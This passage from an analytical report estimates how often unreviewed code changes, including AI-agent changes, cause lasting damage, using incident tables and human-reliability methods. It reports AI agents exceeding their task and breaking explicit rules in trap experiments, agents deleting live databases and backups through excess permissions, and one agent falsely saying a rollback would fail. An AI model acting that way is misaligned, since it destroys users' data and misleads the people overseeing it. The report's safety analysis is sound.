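| The agent went beyond its task | 10 | 21% to 45% |
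| The agent broke an explicit rule | 7 | 0% to 30% |

The researchers had put a known trap in the agent's path, and nobody knows how many real jobs contain one, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. Newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 rebuilt cases it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same cases.

The researchers reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 rebuilt versions, but this headline result is generous. The five main models reproduced it in only 57 versions (53%), and the other reproductions needed older or weaker models, or changes to the rebuilt version. The comparison with and without the hazard is much more convincing.

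The researchers also tested protections. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions. That user approved only what the task required, whereas Grigorev let the real destroy command run because it looked logical. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also helped all five models, and cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate to 2%. An equally long note that didn't mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%, so these must have been cases that the models nearly always got wrong. Such warnings, like written rules, cover only known hazards.

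### What the agent and spreadsheet cases have in common

The same missing safeguards appear repeatedly in the best-documented agent cases:

| Case | Access the task did not need | No separate place to try changes | Problem with backups | Time until the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database | Development shared the live database | The agent wrongly said that a rollback would fail | Not reported |
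| Course platform, February 2026 | The live platform | The new website shared the platform's setup | The command deleted them | About an hour after work began |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the hosting account | Not reported | They appeared to be unavailable | Nine seconds |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Permission to change the live database | The agent used the live database as the scratch copy | They restored only part of the data | About ten minutes after connection |

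In all four cases the owners eventually recovered or rebuilt most or all of the data, which may be unusual. Crane's post had spread widely before Railway found the PocketOS data, while an automated reply had told another Railway customer that a restore was impossible. People may also be more willing to write about an incident that ended well.

Excessive permissions play little part in the spreadsheet cases, since a spreadsheet usually cannot delete anything outside itself. The closest equivalent is that nobody checked the result against an independent record before acting on it. For example, the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com mistakenly sent a customer A$10.5 million and did not notice for seven months, because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund.

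TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an alleged incident in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Spreadsheet faults often take much longer to do damage. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, until inspectors judged the finished building unsafe to open. The repairs cost £16 million.

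How quickly damage happens depends on what the code controls as well as on who wrote it. A person made the mistake in TransAlta's bids, yet the bids became binding before anyone could correct them. Agents can also cause slow damage. In one complaint that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent set up a cloud database far larger than the job required, and the developer discovered it six months later from a $2,400 bill. Fast deletions make better news stories, so slow damage is probably more common than published cases suggest.

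## A worked estimate of how often unreviewed changes do damage

Nobody has followed a large set of unreviewed changes from the first draft to any damage they did, but researchers have measured most of the steps in between. Multiplying those measurements gives an estimate. The calculation starts with a human author because the figures for humans are the best established.

### The calculation for a human author

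This estimate is for a change of 20 steps, where a step is anything the author could get wrong on its own, such as a setting, a condition or a command. We assume 2 faults per 100 steps, near the bottom of the range that industrial inspectors found in code. We also assume that 45% of faults take effect, because 19 of the 42 mistakes in the operator experiment at Rutgers reduced the site's throughput. One careful reader finds about 60% of the faults in a small spreadsheet, and testing on copied traffic caught 66% of the operators' mistakes.

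The chance that the change causes a failure is then:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p* × *e* × *m*)^*n*

Here *p* is the fault rate per step, *e* is the share of faults that take effect, *m* is the share that the checks miss (1 if there are no checks), and *n* is the number of steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults in the change | 20 × 2% | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one fault | 1 − 0.98^20 | 33% |
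| Chance that a given step causes a failure | 2% × 45% | 0.9% |
| Chance that the unreviewed change causes a failure | 1 − (1 − 0.009)^20 | 17% |
| The same after one reader, who misses 40% | 1 − (1 − 0.0036)^20 | 7% |
| The same after a reader and a test that misses 34% of the rest | 1 − (1 − 0.001224)^20 | 2.4% |

About one unreviewed change in six would cause a failure. Having a reviewer read each change reduces that to one in 14, and adding the test reduces it to one in 41.

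Longer changes are much more likely to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if the risk stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. A 40-step change with no checks would therefore fail about 30% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the same formula to find the longest task that an author can complete at a given success rate. For 99% of changes to work, the author in this example could write changes of at most one step without checks, or eight steps with both checks.

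### Which assumptions are doubtful

The 45% includes only mistakes that slowed a site with plenty of spare capacity. Of the 40 mistakes the researchers could reproduce, 29 (73%) had some immediate effect. Using 73% instead raises the failure rate for unreviewed changes from 17% to 25%.

The operators also made about one mistake per task, compared with the 0.4 assumed in the calculation. Their tasks took an hour or more and probably had more than 20 steps, but nobody published the number of commands. The assumption that one reader catches 60% of mistakes comes from spreadsheets, and in some experiments with code the figure was as low as 20%. At 20%, the estimated failure rate would be 13% instead of 7%.

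The most doubtful assumption is that the reader and the test miss faults independently. Under that assumption, 13.6% of faults (40% × 34%) get past both. If the test mostly catches faults that the reader has already found, the two together could miss as many as 34%, which would raise the failure rate from 2.4% to 5.9%.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way of allowing for this overlap. A 1983 guide from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, works through an example in which a reactor is losing cooling water. Under stress, an operator has a 3% chance of misreading a pressure chart. If a second operator's mistakes were independent, both would misread the chart only 0.09% of the time. But the second operator is busy on the telephone and mostly trusts the first, so the guide assumes that about half of the first operator's errors get through. That makes the chance of an uncorrected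 error 1.5%, which is 17 times the figure for independent mistakes.

Applying the same rule to the reader and the test gives a failure rate of 4.7%. That may be too high, because two operators look at the same chart, whereas reading a change and running it on copied traffic are very different checks.

The overlap in errors is probably greater when one AI system checks another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters.

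Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. None of these studies tested code, so the calculation can't use their figures, but they are a good reason not to multiply the miss rates of several AI reviewers as if their errors were independent.

### Adjusting for stress and inexperience

The nuclear guide takes its error rates from Swain and Guttman's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published by Sandia National Labs, which also contains the stress multipliers. An analyst looks up the normal error rate for each action and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the conditions. The normal rate for misreading the pressure chart is 0.6%. Watching the pressure during an emergency requires continual judgement, so the analyst multiplies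 by 5 to get 3%.

Stress raises error rates less when people follow fixed instructions than when they diagnose problems. Moderately high stress multiplies the error rate by 2 for a practised worker and 4 for a novice, compared with 5 and 10 for diagnosis. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, according to the version of the table that Panko reprints.

For the 20-step change, the multipliers have these effects:

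| Human author | Faults per 100 steps | Unreviewed changes that cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Practised, normal conditions | 2 | 17% |
| Practised, stressed, following instructions | 4 | 30% |
| Practised, stressed, diagnosing a problem | 10 | 60% |
| Novice, stressed, diagnosing a problem | 20 | 85% |

These figures are rough. The NRC guide says that its data come largely from tasks outside nuclear plants and that nobody has strictly validated its models. Still, repairing a live system during an outage is much more like the task in the third row than the one in the first.

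The stress multipliers make no sense for a machine author, because a model does not panic during an outage or get bored on a quiet night. The person using it may well be stressed, and may leave out an important fact or approve a command without reading it properly, but those mistakes belong in other parts of the calculation.

Other conditions do change a model's error rate, and researchers can measure their effects directly. In Jouini's tests of cloud configuration, documentation cut the share of accepted files that were wrong from 19% to 6%, and retries and visible rules cut it to 2%. Missing information therefore raised that share roughly 3 to 10 times, about as much as stress raises people's error rates. Cuadron and Gupta found that requests failed about twice as often when the agent started from broken code. Multipliers for AI-written code would have to come from experiments like these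 and be updated with each new model.

### Low, middle and high rates for AI

The machine rates below are three earlier results converted into fault rates per step. The low rate of 0.1% corresponds to Jouini's best result, in which 2% of accepted files were wrong. The middle rate of 1% corresponds to the 19% that were wrong without help. The high rate of 4% is close to the result in *DeployBench*, where the software did not work after 58% of the runs that agents chose to end.

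| Author | Faults per 100 steps | Failures with no checks | After one reader | After a reader and a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, low | 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| AI, middle | 1 | 9% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Human | 2 | 17% | 7% | 2.4% |
| AI, high | 4 | 30% | 13% | 4.8% |

The conversions assume 20 steps per file or task, but nobody has counted the steps. Installing research software probably takes more than 20, in which case the high rate is too high for a single step. The middle row may be too low because Terraform had already rejected many of the harmless faults, so more than 45% of the remaining ones might take effect. If all of them did, 18% of the unreviewed changes would fail, about the same as for a human author.

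*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) implies a much higher failure rate, giving a mean reliability of 0.61 per step. At that reliability, an agent would get through eight steps only 2% of the time, but the paper projects 42%, so the 0.61 figure is not usable here.

AI may also not make errors at a constant rate per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found that models' error rates per step stayed stable as a puzzle with simple, repeated moves grew larger. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that step accuracy is not constant over long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models averaged 76% success on short tasks and 51% on long ones. If the long tasks had about four times as many steps, a constant error rate would have given an average of 34% on them. One model, however, scored 22%, below the 33% that a constant rate would have given it.

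Agents can also notice and correct a mistake partway through a run, which the calculation ignores. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

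### Comparison with recorded failure rates

The calculation gives 2.4% for human changes after review and testing. About 3% of the Azure deployments described earlier were faulty, although people had reviewed and tested them. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* uses an industry benchmark of 4% and says that many organisations now vary from it by three percentage points in either direction. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a financial model by DORA in which the rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, but those figures are inputs to the model, not measurements of real changes.

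The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the choice of 20 steps. With the same fault rate and two checks, a release of 200 steps would fail 22% of the time. The median in DORA's survey, about 12%, would fit a release of about 100 steps. Release size alone could explain the gap between the survey and the calculation, although the survey answers are also estimates.

Company records leave out some failures too. An operator who restarts a slow server may never report a failed change, whereas the Rutgers researchers recorded every command. On the other hand, most companies run more checks than the two in the calculation. The comparison shows that the estimate for reviewed changes is about the right size, but it cannot confirm the 17% for unreviewed changes because no company has published a failure rate for those.

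### From failures to lasting damage

The last factor in the estimate is the share of failures that do lasting damage, meaning harm that remains after the fault is fixed, such as lost records or money. No study has measured this share. The closest figure comes from two British auditors, who guessed that about 5% of major spreadsheets had errors that would have had serious consequences if nobody had caught them.

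The share must vary enormously from one system to another. It could be well under 1% where the owner can undo every change within minutes, and above 50% for a command that acts on the only copy of a database. This table gives the number of unreviewed 20-step changes in every 10,000 that would do lasting damage:

| AI fault rate | If 1% of failures do lasting damage | If 5% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
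| Low | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| Middle | 9 | 43 | 430 |
| High | 30 | 150 | 1,520 |

For an ordinary system with backups that probably work, the 5% column is a reasonable choice. It gives an estimate of 4 to 150 damaging changes per 10,000, with a middle figure of about 40. This estimate applies to changes of about 20 steps that reach a live system without human review or testing.

Nuclear analysts find which inputs matter most by changing them one at a time. In the NRC example, making two displays easier to read lowers the chance of a failure from 7.3% to 4.2%, and the guide suggests weighing that gain against the cost of new displays. When we vary the inputs here the same way, the AI fault rate has the most effect on the number of failures, and the share of failures that nobody can fully undo has the most effect on the damage. That share has the widest range of any input and no data behind it, but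 it is also the easiest for an owner to change, by testing the backups and removing an agent's permission to delete them.

### What happens when the number of changes triples

The total damage customers experience is the number of changes multiplied by the average damage per change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, so the average damage per change would have to fall by 68% for the total to stay the same.

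That company also had a smaller share of its changes reviewed by people, down from 89% to 68%. Suppose it had started with 1,000 changes a month, with the middle AI fault rate throughout, and that every human review was a careful reading:

| | Changes | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 4.1% | 41 |
| After | 3,100 | 5.2% | 160 |
| After, with every change also tested on copied traffic | 3,100 | 1.8% | 56 |

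The number of failures almost quadruples, mostly because there are more changes. Even a test that catches two-thirds of the remaining faults still leaves more failures than before. The company's actual records look better than this estimate because the share of changes it reverted did not rise, but counting reverts misses many kinds of failure.

A higher total may still be worth accepting if the additional changes are valuable enough.

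### A few very large losses

Suppose 43 of 10,000 changes do lasting damage, as in the middle estimate. Forty-two of them cost $1,000 each, and one destroys a customer database and costs $1 million. The average loss is about $104 per change. Without the database loss, the average would be about $4.

A company that had made only 1,000 such changes would have a 90% chance of never having had the $1 million loss. It would probably estimate the average at around $4, about 25 times too low. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses last year's records to budget for damage.

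Spreadsheet errors follow a similar pattern. The Dartmouth study that measured the effects of errors published amounts for ten files, and the two largest amounts made up about 71% of the total. These amounts were errors in the spreadsheets' figures, not money lost, but they show that the size of a typical error may be a poor guide to the total.

### What a clean record proves

People often trust an agent because it has never damaged anything. Suppose it has done *n* jobs without damage, and each job has the same unknown chance *p* of doing damage. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

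(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Jobs without damage | Damage rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 47 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

It would take about 700 jobs without damage to show that an agent's damage rate is below the middle estimate of 43 in 10,000. If a single mistake could cost $1 million, an average loss of $10,000 per job would still be possible after 300 jobs without damage.

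The rule assumes that the jobs are independent and that future jobs will resemble past ones. Running one script safely on 1,000 identical websites is closer to one independent job than to 1,000. A new model version, a new database or broader permissions should restart the count, at least in part. Few users of AI agents will keep the same model long enough to run 30,000 comparable jobs.

### The case against using human rates

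A critic could reject the human figures altogether. People make mistakes at similar rates in many tasks because they share limits of memory and attention. AI models do not have those limits, so there is no reason to expect a base error rate of 1% to 5%, or any stable rate. A model's error rate may be zero for one kind of command and 100% for another.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, add that society has built its checks around human weaknesses. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. People also tend to go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, and often admit that they don't know. Schneier and Sanders argue that models make mistakes at seemingly random times and with complete confidence, so a reviewer cannot tell where to look for them.

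Later tests contradicted part of this argument. They found that models' errors are far from random, since a model often fails the same task on every attempt. Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers, but that does little good when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Repeated errors do strengthen the critic's main point, because an average rate is a poor guide to a particular command if the model always gets that command right or always gets it wrong.

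The calculation needs a human fault rate only when a human wrote the code. For AI-written code, the first link, the fault rate, can come from tests of the model on similar work, as it does in the table of low, middle and high rates. The other links depend less on who wrote the code. A wrong address in a Prisma command wipes the same database whether a person or an agent typed it, and recovery depends on whether the backup works.

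The detection figures from human studies are harder to defend. Readers found 60% of the errors that people had made or planted in spreadsheets, but they might find fewer in AI-written code that looks neat and correct but is wrong in unfamiliar ways. If they found only 30%, the middle failure rate after one reader would be about 6% instead of 3.5%. An experiment could settle this by giving reviewers code with real faults, some written by people and some by AI, without saying which was which, and comparing how many faults they found in each.
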